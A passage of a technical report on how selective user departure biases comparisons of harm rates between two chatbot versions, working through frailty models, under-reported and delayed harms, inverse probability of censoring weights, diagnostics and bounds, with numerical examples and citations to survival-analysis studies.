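A team watching version B's weekly figures would see its harm rate fall by two thirds and might credit a new filter or a system prompt change. Even if the team divides by active time, version B still looks 41% safer than an equally harmful version A.

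Bartlett and colleagues note that such effects are smaller when the event is rare or when people differ only modestly in risk. As with first harms, though, rarity does little to reduce these effects when users often leave.

### Model a hidden trait

A company that has not recorded exposure can try a joint frailty model, which assumes that a hidden trait raises or lowers both the harm rate and the departure rate. Medical statisticians call the trait frailty. Toenges and Jahn-Eimermacher (2019), in *Marginal hazard ratio estimates in joint frailty models for heart failure trials*, give a common form of the model. For a chat service, it would be

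harm rate = Z × baseline harm rate × version's effect on harm

departure rate = Z^α × baseline departure rate × version's effect on departure

Z is the user's hidden trait, with mean 1 and variance θ. If α is positive, users with a high harm rate also tend to leave sooner. If α is zero, the trait has no effect on departures.

Repeated harms give the model much of its information about Z, because a user who has already met several harms probably has a high value. Cortese and Scheike give the formula for the case in which α is 1 and Z follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities. For a user who is still active,

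expected harm rate = the version's harm rate × (1 + θ × harms so far) / (1 + θ × [H + L])

Here H and L are the version's harm and departure rates for a user with Z = 1, each added up over the time so far. Suppose θ is 1, the harm rate is 0.1 a week, and the departure rate is 0.05 a week. After ten weeks, H is 1 and L is 0.5. Under the model, the expected rate is then 0.04 harms a week for a user who has had none and 0.16 for a user who has had three.

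Users who are still active average 0.1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.067 harms a week. If version B had the same harm rate but a departure rate of 0.15, its average would be 0.1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.040, so a simple comparison in week 10 would make B look 40% safer. A correctly specified joint frailty model would attribute the whole gap to the loss of susceptible users and estimate no difference in harmfulness.

That result depends on strong assumptions. Throughout the test, the version must multiply every user's harm rate by one constant factor and every user's departure rate by another. The analyst must choose a distribution for the unobserved Z. Given Z and the recorded traits, earlier harms must not affect later harms or departures.

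Both of this report's examples break these rules. In the example with r and q, harms cause the departures, and an analyst using the model would tend to attribute the link between harm and departure to a hidden trait. In the two-type example, exposure affects departures from version B but not from version A, so no single value of α fits both. The analyst could use a separate α for each version and add past harms as a predictor, but a more complicated model needs more data.

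The main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of data. If hardly any users are harmed twice, the records contain little information about how much users differ. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) warns that the software may fail to reach a solution when events are few, and that the estimated effects apply to people with a given level of frailty and are not averages over the population. It lists R packages for all three approaches: reReg for the Ghosh-Lin model, WA for the rate while active, and frailtypack for joint frailty models.

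In one situation, a company can do without the frailty model. Toenges and Jahn-Eimermacher show that if a treatment has no effect on deaths, the ordinary ratio of event rates is correct even when a hidden trait links events and deaths, because selection changes both groups in the same way. Their example is a heart failure trial in which the drug candesartan affected hospital admissions but not deaths.

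A company should compare when users leave each version before it compares repeated harms. Similar departure curves are reassuring, but they don't prove that the same kinds of user are leaving. Version B might drive away more high-exposure users and fewer low-exposure users than version A, even if the total number of departures is the same.

### Harms that users do not report

All of these methods start from a list of recorded harms. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* (Orué, Dinart and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the researchers have identified every event and its time. A company that counts harms from user reports cannot assume this, because a harmed user may leave without reporting anything.

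Suppose that 1% of conversations with either version are harmful. After a harmful conversation, 20% of version A's users and 50% of version B's leave silently, and everyone else reports the harm. The reported rates are

version A: 1% × (1 − 0.20) = 0.8%

version B: 1% × (1 − 0.50) = 0.5%

Version B appears 37.5% safer. It would continue to look safer until its true rate passed 1.6%, when its reported rate would be half that, 0.8%, the same as version A's. Under-reporting by the users who stay doesn't change the ratio if it is equally common for both versions. If only a tenth of them report, the rates fall to 0.08% and 0.05%, and version B still appears 37.5% safer.

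Here, a departure leaves a harm that has already happened unrecorded, whereas in the earlier examples it hid only what would have happened afterwards. The user's record looks the same as that of someone who left unharmed, so no survival method can recover the event. An Aalen-Johansen estimate and a mean cumulative count would both treat the user as having left unharmed. A joint frailty model might show that people who leave tend to have a higher risk, but it could not identify which of them had been harmed.

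Automatically labelling every output avoids this problem because the classifier can label an answer as soon as the model produces it, whether or not the user returns. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations in each arm and never flags a harmless one, the measured rate is 0.8% in both arms. This is below the true rate of 1%, but the comparison still correctly shows no difference between the two versions.

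The comparison is also wrong if the classifier catches a smaller share of one version's harms. For example, a retrained model may phrase dangerous advice more gently, and a classifier trained on the old model's answers may miss it. If the classifier catches 80% of version A's harms and 60% of version B's, two versions with the same true harm rate of 1% will have measured rates of 0.8% and 0.6%.

False alarms cause a different error. Suppose that in both arms the classifier catches 80% of harms but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. True rates of 1% and 2% would then appear as 1.79% and 2.58%, so a version that is twice as harmful would look only 44% worse. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading can measure both kinds of error by checking a random sample of conversations from each arm, including some that the classifier did not flag. The sample should include the final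 conversations of users who left. Reviewers also need each user's earlier messages, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that many answers are dangerous only for the person who received them.

User reports remain useful for finding harms that the classifier misses. The company can also estimate how often users report harms by checking what share of the confirmed harms in each arm they reported. If they reported 80% for version A and 50% for version B, dividing the reported rates of 0.8% and 0.5% by these shares gives 1% for both. This correction assumes that users report the harms the classifier missed as often as those it caught, but users and the classifier may well both miss subtle harms.

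### Harms that show only later

Some harmful answers look harmless when the model gives them. A user might ask how to taper a medicine, follow the model's plausible schedule, and fall ill a month later. If the company learns of such harms only when users mention them in later conversations, it won't count harms to users who leave before reporting them.

Suppose that 1% of users of each version receive such an answer, that its effects appear after four weeks, and that every affected user who is still active mentions them. With departure rates of 0.05 a week for version A and 0.15 for version B, 82% and 55% of the affected users would still be active after four weeks. The company would record harm rates of 0.82% for A and 0.55% for B, even though the versions are equally harmful. Sharma and colleagues' search for signs of harm in Claude conversations has the same limitation when those signs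 appear only after the user has acted on the advice, because the user has to come back and write about it.

Stored conversations let the company find some of the harms it did not record at the time. When it learns that a kind of answer is dangerous, it can relabel all past outputs under the new standard, in both arms, including outputs given to users who have since left. It should date each harm to when the answer was given, so that early harms discovered late are not counted as late harms. It should also allow answers from the final weeks of a test as much time to show their effects as earlier answers had.

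To compare illness, self-harm or financial loss, the company would have to contact everyone assigned to each version, or a random sample of them, after the same interval, because labelling the outputs again does not show what happened to the people who received them. The company would also have to contact people who stopped using the service, who may be the hardest to reach.

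## Weight the users who stay

When a company cannot reach the people who left, it can estimate what would have happened to them from similar users who stayed. Suppose four of ten active users with the same history leave. If each of the other six counts as 10/6, or about 1.67, users, the six represent all ten. This method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting, estimates the controlled direct effect, which is the difference in risk between the two versions if nobody left.

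James Robins introduced weighted versions of the Kaplan-Meier estimator and Cox regression in 1993. *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) applied them to a trial of two drugs for preventing pneumonia in people with AIDS. Patients assigned to bactrim developed pneumonia significantly later than those assigned to pentamidine, but the two groups' survival did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). Many patients had switched drugs or stopped treatment, so Robins and Finkelstein ended each patient's record at the first switch or stop and used health measurements taken during the trial to weight the patients who continued. This analysis gave evidence that bactrim improved survival.

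### How to calculate the weights

With weekly data, each user's weight comes from a running product:

weight in week s = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₛ₋₁)

Here p₁ is the user's estimated chance of returning after week 1, given everything recorded about them by then, p₂ is the same chance after week 2, and so on. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) builds its censoring weights the same way. In week 4, a user with chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 has a weight of 1/0.513, or 1.95.

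The full calculation has five steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each week in which a user was active and unharmed. Record the user's history up to the end of that week and whether they came back. The closing date of the test does not count as a departure.
2. For each version separately, fit a model that predicts the chance of coming back from the history. Logistic regression is the usual choice.
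3. Multiply each user's predicted chances together and take the inverse.
4. For each week, divide the weighted number of first harms by the weighted number of users who were active and unharmed at the start of the week. This gives a weighted hazard.
5. Combine the hazards as the Kaplan-Meier estimator does: risk = 1 − (1 − hazard in week 1) × (1 − hazard in week 2) × …

To get a confidence interval, the analyst can repeat steps 2 to 5 on many random samples of users drawn with replacement. Kawahara and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for the prostate cancer trial.

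Step 2 uses a separate model for each version because the versions may drive away different people, as in the two-type example. A single model for both versions would need a term that lets the effect of exposure differ between them.

The next table applies the weights to 100,000 users of version B, assuming that the company knows each user's type.

| Version B | Start | End of week 5 | End of week 10 |
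|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure users active and unharmed | 20,000 | 2,991 | 447 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Low-exposure users active and unharmed | 80,000 | 60,766 | 46,156 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Harm hazard per week, unweighted | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Harm hazard per week, weighted | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

After weighting, version B's hazards match version A's. The unweighted estimate of ten-week risk, one minus Kaplan-Meier, is 14.9% for version A and 9.5% for version B. Weighting raises version B's estimate to 14.9%, the correct value for both versions.

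*Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to turn these weights into a risk and favours the one described here, especially when events are few or censoring is heavy. One alternative averages the weights of the users still active and unharmed, counting everyone else as zero, but the resulting unharmed share can rise over time or exceed 100%. Two others use only harmed users, and they require some chance of observing a first harm at every time it could occur. A ten-week test fails that requirement because many users' first harm would come after week 10. When Chen and colleagues applied the alternatives to a long-running study of women with HIV, the survival curves differed meaningfully.

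If the histories fall into a few fixed groups, the company may not need weights. It can calculate one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate for each group, then average the results in proportion to each group's share of users on the first day. In the example this again gives 14.9%. Weighting becomes useful when there are many traits, or when they change during the test.

### What has to be true

*Constructing inverse probability weights for marginal structural models* lists four conditions for weighting: consistency, exchangeability, positivity and a correct model for the weights. Consistency requires the company to specify what would keep people using the service. For departures from a chat service, the others mean:

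- **Exchangeability:** the company recorded every shared cause of harm and departure before the user left.
- **Positivity:** every kind of user has some chance of staying.
- **Correct model:** the estimated chances of staying are close to the true ones.

Tassistro, Bernasconi and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events in single-arm clinical trials*, tested what happens when some of these conditions fail. They simulated cancer patients who could have a side effect or a relapse, and tried to estimate what the risk of the side effect would be if relapses never happened. Two traits, present in 30% and 40% of patients, raised the risk of the side effect. The four scenarios differed in how these traits affected relapse, and each had 1,000 simulated datasets of 300 patients.

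When neither trait affected relapse, every method was right on average, including the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate. When only the first trait affected relapse, the ordinary estimate was biased, but weighting by that trait removed the bias. When both traits affected relapse, weighting by both removed the bias, and weighting by just one reduced it. Recording some of the shared causes can therefore help, although a partial correction does not always reduce the error.

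In the remaining scenario, the second trait affected relapse only in patients without the first. Weighting overestimated the risk even with both traits in the model, because the model applied the same effect of the second trait to everyone. Adding the interaction between the traits fixed this. Methods that modelled the side effect directly did not need the interaction and gave less variable estimates than weighting. A chat company could make the same mistake if, for example, refusals drive away new users but not long-standing ones.

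Weighting also assumes that the company wants to know what would happen if nobody left. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (Wen, Sarvet and Young, 2025) distinguishes this from what happens to everyone assigned to a treatment, including people whose records end early, for instance because they deleted a study app. The two answers agree if deleting the app has no effect on the outcome. If it does, they can differ even when researchers have measured every shared cause of deletion and the outcome. In simulations, the gap was larger when about 56% of records ended early than when about 28% did.

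If a survey measures users' mental health after three months, leaving could easily affect the result. A user may recover after quitting a sycophantic chatbot or get worse after losing a supportive one. Weighting the answers of users who stayed would estimate what all users' health would have been if everyone had kept using the chatbot, so it could miss both changes.

### Which records to use

A chat service has far more information about its users than most trials have about their patients. Records that could predict both harm and departure include:

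- the topics a user raises, and how often they raise risky ones
- a risk score for the user's messages
- earlier near-misses, such as answers that the classifier rated just below the threshold for harm
- signs of frustration, such as complaints or repeated requests
- how often and how long the user chats

The records must be accurate. Suppose the company in the two-type example cannot observe exposure, but has a score from the first day that flags some users as high-exposure. The next table shows the estimates for version B when the company weights by this flag. Version A's estimate is 14.9% in every row, because whether its users leave does not depend on exposure.

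| High-exposure users flagged | Low-exposure users wrongly flagged | Estimated risk, version B |
|---|---|---|
| No score | No score | 9.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 95% | 1% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 14.9% |

A score that flags 80% of high-exposure users and 10% of the others, which many teams would consider good, removes only a fifth of the error. On the first day, two thirds of the flagged users are high-exposure, but they leave faster than the low-exposure users flagged by mistake. By week 10, the flagged users who remain are mostly low-exposure, and giving them more weight cannot replace the high-exposure users who left.

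Records from the first day also miss anything that changes later. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), an experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, used a logistic regression on 14 traits measured beforehand to model whether users became inactive. That suits its purpose of comparing departure rates between randomized groups. Weights for a harm comparison must also account for later changes, because a user who was calm at the start may become distressed in week 4 and then be more likely both to leave and to encounter a harm. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) extends weighted Kaplan-Meier estimates to this situation by letting the chance of censoring depend on the patient's changing history.

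The order of events within a week matters too. If someone gets two alarming replies on Tuesday and quits that evening, the history must include those replies, or the departure will look unexplained in the model. Wen and colleagues suggest intervals of a day for detailed electronic records and a week for studies with weekly visits. Chat logs have exact times, so a company could use days or even single sessions.

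The version itself partly determines some of these records. Version B may cause more near-misses and more frustration than version A. Comparing the versions' harm hazards among users with the same current frustration, for example by adding frustration to a Cox regression, removes any effect that B has on harm through frustration. It can also create a false difference between the versions if an unrecorded trait affects both frustration and harm. Weighting avoids these problems by using frustration only to predict who leaves. The frustrated users who stay then represent those who left, and harm that results from frustration still counts against the version that caused the frustration.

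Like a harm classifier, a frustration detector trained on conversations with version A may miss complaints that version B provokes, which would leave more of B's departures unexplained. Fitting a separate departure model for each version does not solve this, because the data for B would still lack the complaints the detector missed.

Someone who has sent no messages for six days may already have left. Including those six days in the history would predict departure almost perfectly but leave almost no comparable users who stayed, so it is better to measure use from before the silence began. The company should also leave out records that predict departure but are unrelated to harm, such as app crashes on one type of phone, because they make the weights more variable without removing bias.

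### When hardly anyone stays

Positivity fails completely if version B closes the account of every user who asks three flagged questions. No such user remains to represent those who left, so the company can't calculate a weight. It then has to limit the comparison to a period or a group of users in which some people stay.

More often, a few users stay. About 450 of the 20,000 high-exposure users assigned to version B are still active and unharmed at the end of week 10, and each has a weight of about 20. High-exposure users account for 16% of version B's first harms that week (about 44 of 281) but 66% of the weighted total. Estimating the weights separately for each user type gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 percentage points around version B's ten-week risk, compared with ±0.2 for version A.

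This gets much worse when harms are rare. If harm hazards were a hundred times lower, only about one high-exposure user of version B would have a first harm in week 10, and its weight would make it count as 15 to 20 harms. One more or one fewer such harm would change the week's result considerably, even in an arm of 100,000 people.

Kawahara and colleagues simulated near-failures of positivity, in which almost everyone with certain traits had the competing event. In samples of 100,000, the standard error of the weighted risk difference was about 0.3 percentage points without a near-failure and up to 2 points with one. In the prostate cancer trial, the largest weight was 14.4, compared with only 3.4 for the separable direct effect, which does not require the analyst to imagine that nobody has the competing event.

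Analysts often truncate large weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated the effects of truncating treatment weights, which work in the same way as censoring weights. In one set of simulated trials with 500 patients, the true treatment effect was −0.987.

| Truncation | Average error | Standard error |
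|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.97 |
| Below the 1st and above the 99th percentile | 0.053 | 0.83 |
| Below the 5th and above the 95th percentile | 0.168 | 0.66 |

Truncation made the estimates less variable but more biased. With 500 patients, the estimates of this effect varied so much that truncation was worthwhile. It would be less useful to a company with millions of users, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias from a percentile cap.

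The two-type example shows how a percentile cap can go wrong. The percentiles in the next table are for the users active at each moment.

| Cap on version B's weights | Estimated ten-week risk |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 99th percentile | 14.8% |
| A fixed value of 10 | 14.5% |
| 95th percentile | 11.5% |
| No weighting | 9.5% |

Shortly before the end of week 5, high-exposure users fall below 5% of version B's active users. From then on, the 95th percentile of the weights is a low-exposure user's weight, so capping there gives everyone the same weight and cancels the correction. Capping at the 99th percentile does little damage only because high-exposure users do not fall below 1% until the last day of the test, and it would fail in the same way in a longer test.

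Capping had a similar effect in a study of medical tests, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*. Doctors had measured a marker of heart damage in only some cases, so the researchers weighted those cases to represent the rest. Weighting raised the estimated share of positive results from 8.01% to 11.06%, but capping the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles lowered it to 8.61%. The cap undid about 80% of the increase, and the data do not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

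A company should therefore publish its estimates with several caps and without any. If the estimates differ materially, comparing the versions over a shorter period may be more useful than finding a better cap. At the end of week 5, for example, version B still has almost 3,000 active, unharmed high-exposure users, each with a weight of 4.5.

### Add a model of the harm

Doubly robust methods combine the departure model with a second model, which predicts harm from the user's history. For a single outcome, such as whether a user would be harmed in the next week if they stayed, the estimate is the average over all users of

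predicted harm + (1 if the user stayed, 0 if not) / (chance of staying) × (actual harm − predicted harm)

The first term uses the harm model's prediction for every user, including those who left. The second corrects those predictions using the users who stayed. If the harm model is right, its errors average to zero among users with the same history, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate in large samples. If the weights are right, the weighted errors correct a wrong harm model. The estimate is therefore reliable in large samples when either the harm model or the weights are right, and the analyst does not need to know which.

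Spreafico recommends such methods, among others, when some users have very little chance of staying. They can reduce the influence of large weights, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are small when the predictions are good. However, a harm model fitted mainly to low-exposure users may predict badly for the high-exposure users who left. Both models also rely on the same recorded history, so using two does not correct for a cause of both harm and leaving that the company never recorded.

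### Which problems the diagnostics can find

Several checks can reveal a poor departure model or a shortage of comparable users. The company should run them for each version and each week, since the group of active users keeps changing.

**Size of the weights.** Analysts usually check stabilized weights, which are the original weights multiplied by the average chance of staying to that week. Their mean should be close to 1, and Spreafico treats values of about 20 or more as a sign of trouble. Stabilizing does not change the estimate described earlier, because the multiplier is the same for all users and cancels out. At the end of week 10, version B's stabilized weights are 10.3 for high-exposure users and 0.85 for low-exposure users, with a mean of 0.94. These would pass both checks, although two thirds of the week's weighted harms come from a few dozen people. The company should also report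 how many harms account for most of the weighted total.

The **effective sample size** is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted users that would give the same precision. In the study of the heart marker, 4,608 measured cases had an effective sample size of 1,363, or 30%, and the largest stabilized weight was 35.7.

After weighting, the users who have not left should resemble everyone assigned to a version on the first day. This balance check must include users who have been harmed, because dropping them would also change the mix of users. In version B's arm, high-exposure users make up 2% of those who have not left by week 10. Weighting raises their share to 20%, which matches the first day.

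If the departure model is accurate, about 60% of the users it gives a 60% chance of returning should return. The company can test this on users whose data it did not use to fit the model, and should separately test groups such as new users or people who raise risky topics.

These checks cannot detect a shared cause that nobody recorded. If the company in the two-type example has no record of exposure, its departure model gives all of version B's users the same chance of staying in a given week. Every stabilized weight is then 1, the effective sample size is 100% of the active users, and the predicted return rates are correct, but the estimate is still 9.5% instead of 14.9%.

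More data of the same kind would not reveal the error. A different version B could have users who are all alike, with a harm hazard that falls from 0.020 to 0.006 a week over the ten weeks, a departure hazard that falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and departures that are unrelated to future harm. It would produce the same pattern of first harms and departures as the original, but 9.5% would be the correct answer. Tassistro and colleagues therefore describe independence between the two events as an assumption that researchers cannot test.

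A correction that changes little is also hard to interpret. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes weighting as creating a pseudo-population that represents people with similar recorded traits, so weighting can correct only for those traits. Tassistro and colleagues analysed records of 3,691 children with leukaemia, of whom 99 developed severe bone damage and 725 relapsed, died or had another treatment failure first. Adjusting for the children's risk group and age barely changed the estimated risk of bone damage. They said this may be because bone damage and treatment failure had little connection, or because risk group and age captured little of it.

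*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) has the same ambiguity. People talked to a chatbot representing the other political side or to a control chatbot, and somewhat fewer of the first group returned a week later. Of the 1,104 participants, 924 returned, and the researchers weighted them by assigned chatbot, initial political attitudes, age, gender and recruitment group. The result hardly changed, and they concluded that selective departure was not hiding an effect. But the weights did not account for how the conversations went, so they could not correct for people who stayed away because a conversation had upset them.

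*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on an online platform in which the treatment affected how many users left. The difference disappeared after adjustment for users' recorded characteristics, and the paper concludes that no selection remained among the treated users. This does not follow, because an unrecorded trait could still determine which users leave even when the adjusted departure rates are equal.

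A company that reports a weighted comparison should therefore list the records used to compute the weights and name the likely shared causes of harm and leaving that it could not measure. After adjusting for the measured causes, it can vary the assumed strength of the unmeasured ones, as *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) does.

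## Bound the answer when the reasons for leaving are unmeasured

Weighting corrects only for causes of harm and departure that the company recorded. If the company suspects that an important cause is missing, it can calculate the range of answers that fit its data instead of a single estimate. It would usually bound the controlled direct effect, which is the difference in risk between the two versions if nobody left.

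### Why the logs cannot settle the question

Imagine that every user has a harm time, when they would first meet a harm if they never left, and a departure time, when they would leave if they never met one. The log shows only the earlier of the two. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that such data cannot show whether the two times are independent, however large the sample. The proof constructs an independent population that fits any log:

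1. From the log, calculate the harm hazard h(t) and the departure hazard d(t) among active, unharmed users.
2. Invent a population whose harm times have hazard h(t) and whose departure times have hazard d(t), with no link between them.
3. In that population, the share of users still active and unharmed falls at the rate h(t) + d(t), exactly as in the log. First harms and departures therefore also occur as often as in the log.

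The alternative version B described under weighting, with a ten-week risk of 9.5% instead of 14.9%, is a population of this kind.

Tsiatis gives an example with two fatal diseases, in which the chance that an animal would outlive time t on the first disease and time c on the second is

exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

If the first disease were the only risk, it would kill 63.2% of the animals within ten units of time. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 86.5%. The independent model would fit the data perfectly, and Tsiatis warns that researchers should not take such a fit as confirmation of independence.

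*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds when users' traits are recorded. These conditions cover only two families of models, one in which traits multiply the hazards and one in which they shorten or lengthen the time to an event. A company that relies on them therefore replaces an assumption about independence with one about the form of the model.

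### The range without assumptions

A. V. Peterson published the widest range in 1976. After ten weeks, each user falls into one of three groups. Some met a harm before leaving, and they would have met it if nobody could leave. Others are still active and unharmed. Only the users who left unharmed have an unknown outcome, and at the extremes either none or all of them would have met a harm by week 10. So

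cumulative incidence of harm ≤ risk if nobody left ≤ cumulative incidence of harm + share who left unharmed

| Two-type example | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12.0% | 48.4% |
| Version B | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| B minus A | −41.2 points | +41.4 points |

The lowest possible difference is version B's lowest risk minus version A's highest, and the highest possible difference is B's highest risk minus A's lowest. The true difference is zero, near the middle of this range, but the data alone are consistent with either version being far more dangerous.

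Adding more users would not narrow this range, because its width is the sum of the shares who left unharmed, 36.4% and 46.2%. Recording exposure would not narrow it either, unless the company also assumes that leavers resemble stayers of the same exposure type. Without that assumption, the risk for version B is between 20.6% and 97.8% for high-exposure users and between 3.8% and 42.3% for low-exposure users. Averaging these limits over the two types gives the same limits as before, 7.2% and 53.4%.

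Shortening the test to one week narrows the range for the difference, but not enough. The range is still 14 percentage points wide, while about 2% of users have met a harm with either version. Rarer harms make the range even wider relative to the risk. If the harm hazards were a hundred times lower, version A's ten-week risk would lie between 0.16% and 39.5%.

Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that the limits are as tight as possible at any single date, but not for a whole curve. The risk must also rise between any two dates by at least as much as the cumulative incidence does. If version A's risk were at its upper limit of 28.8% in week 5, it would have to reach at least 33.2% by week 10. So when a company plots the limits week by week, some of the curves that fit between them are impossible.

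### What sorting the departures adds

The company can narrow the range sharply if it has labelled departures as related or unrelated to the version, and the unrelated ones are independent of harm. It can then censor the unrelated departures and apply Peterson's argument only to the related ones.

In the two-type example, version A has no related departures, so its risk is fixed at 14.9%. Version B's risk lies between 8.6%, the share of users harmed before leaving, and 23.2%, which also includes the users it drives away before they are harmed. B's risk minus A's is therefore between −6.3 and +8.2 percentage points. This range is less than a fifth as wide as the original one, but it includes zero, so either version could be safer.

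It also depends on the labels. The next table shows what happens when the company does not know users' exposure and labels some of version B's related departures as unrelated.

| Related departures labelled unrelated | Range for version B | Range for B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% to 23.2% | −6.3 to +8.2 points |
| Half | 9.0% to 16.6% | −5.9 to +1.7 points |
| 80% | 9.3% to 12.4% | −5.6 to −2.5 points |

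Worse labels produce a narrower range. If 80% of the labels were wrong, the company would conclude that version B is certainly safer, even though the versions are equally harmful. A narrow range therefore doesn't show that the labels are good, so the company should repeat the calculation with the doubtful departures moved to the related group.

Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, deal with the case in which no labels exist. Their method is for outcomes measured at a fixed date, such as a survey of users' mental health after three months, and they applied it to insurance records on antipsychotic drugs and diabetes. For users with the same recorded traits, their central formula amounts to

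true difference = difference among respondents + m(B) × gap(B) − m(A) × gap(A)

Here m is the share of an arm whose answers are missing for an informative reason, and the gap is the risk among those people minus the risk among respondents.

Suppose that 10% of version A's respondents and 8% of version B's report worse mental health, and that 30% of A's users and 40% of B's don't respond. Without assumptions, the difference could be anything from −32.2 to +37.8 points. Now suppose that all of A's missing answers are uninformative, and that 20% of the people with informatively missing answers in B's arm got worse. If q is the informative share of B's missing answers, the true difference is

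−2 + 0.40 × q × (20 − 8) points

This reaches zero when q is about 42%, a value called the tipping point. Rubinstein and colleagues recommend finding the tipping point when nobody knows the share in advance, because readers can then judge whether a share of 42% is plausible. They still need evidence from outside the survey to judge that.

### Multiply the harm rate after departure

The same approach works for the time to a first harm. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, use a multiplier, ρ, which compares people who have left with people who have not:

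harm hazard of departed users, had they stayed = ρ × harm hazard of active users

The result is Peterson's lower limit when ρ is 0, one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate when ρ is 1, and Peterson's upper limit as ρ goes to infinity. The calculation tracks how many departed users would still be unharmed. Suppose that at the start of a week, 60 of 100 users are active and unharmed, 30 have left and would still be unharmed, and the harm hazard among active users is 2%. With ρ = 3, the hazard among departed users is 6%, so the week adds 60 × 2% = 1.2 harms among active users and 30 × 6% = 1.8 among departed ones.

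| ρ in the two-type example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Infinite | 48.4% | 53.4% |

If version A's multiplier is 1, version B looks safer until B's multiplier reaches about 3.7. The company has to decide whether B's departed users could have been 3.7 times as likely to encounter a harm as those who stayed. In this example, B's true multiplier starts at 2.5 and rises past that threshold to about 4, because most of the early leavers are high-exposure users.

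A range that seems cautious can still be too narrow. Slud and Rubinstein suggest multipliers between ½ and 2 as an example of a weak assumption. Applying that range to both versions here would give a difference between about −9 and −2 points, which wrongly rules out zero.

When the assumption is right, it makes the answer much more precise. Slud and Rubinstein studied 167 men in a prostate cancer trial who had died, 113 of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lung. They estimated what share would have gone 51 months without a fatal heart attack if nothing else had killed them. Peterson's limits were 17.4% and 43.1%. Assuming multipliers between ½ and 2 narrowed the range to 25.7%–35.8%.

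They also found that assuming censoring is independent of risk causes noticeable error only when censoring is heavy and strongly linked to risk. In one calculation, five groups of equal size had death rates from 1 to 5, and the groups at highest risk also left fastest. When true survival had fallen to 20%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31.2%. If the groups at highest risk left slowest instead, the estimate was 8.7%. About two thirds of the people in these examples left before dying, which is a high share for a trial but may not be for a consumer app.

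To choose a range for ρ, Slud and Rubinstein recommend comparing the known risk factors of people who left with those of people who stayed. A chat company could compare the two groups' average risk scores just before the leavers departed. If the leavers' predicted hazard is twice as high, 2 is a sensible starting value for ρ. The range should extend well beyond 2, since imperfect scores usually understate such differences.

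### A multiplier in an HIV trial

*Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) used a multiplier in a reanalysis of two trials of an antibody against HIV. Of the 4,611 participants, 174 were diagnosed with HIV, and the records of 3,385 others ended before day 601.

For each of those 3,385 people, Liu and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in what might have happened next. They repeated this 50 times, combined the results, and compared the antibody and placebo groups by the average number of days without an HIV diagnosis up to day 601. They then multiplied the infection hazard after the end of each record by a chosen number, which could differ between the two groups.

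| Infection hazard after a record ends | Antibody's advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As the model predicts | 5.31 days | 0.85 to 9.76 |
| Doubled in both groups | 5.59 days | 1.11 to 10.07 |
| Doubled with the antibody only | 4.59 days | 0.14 to 9.05 |
| Tripled with the antibody only | 3.93 days | −0.53 to 8.38 |
| Doubled with the antibody, halved with placebo | 4.07 days | −0.38 to 8.52 |

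Changing the multiplier equally in both groups made little difference. Raising it only in the antibody group weakened the result, and the interval began to include zero at a multiplier somewhere between two and three. A company should therefore vary each version's multiplier separately, because a new version may drive away a different kind of user than the old one.

The result was fairly stable partly because records ended late. The median record ended on day 561, and about three quarters ended between days 540 and 599, mostly because the trial was closing. Even an extreme multiplier changes little when it applies only to the last 40 days of a 601-day trial. Users of a chat service can leave in the first week, so the same multiplier could affect the result far more.

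Liu and colleagues also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away the antibody's apparent effect, a hazard ratio of 0.79. In each group, the factor would need a risk ratio of about 1.5 with both HIV infection and staying under observation. The measured traits were only weakly associated with censoring, with hazard ratios of 0.96 to 1.06. This is mildly reassuring, but 1.5 is the strength needed to explain away the point estimate, and the confidence interval (0.58 to 1.08) already included no effect.

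### Bounds for different kinds of user

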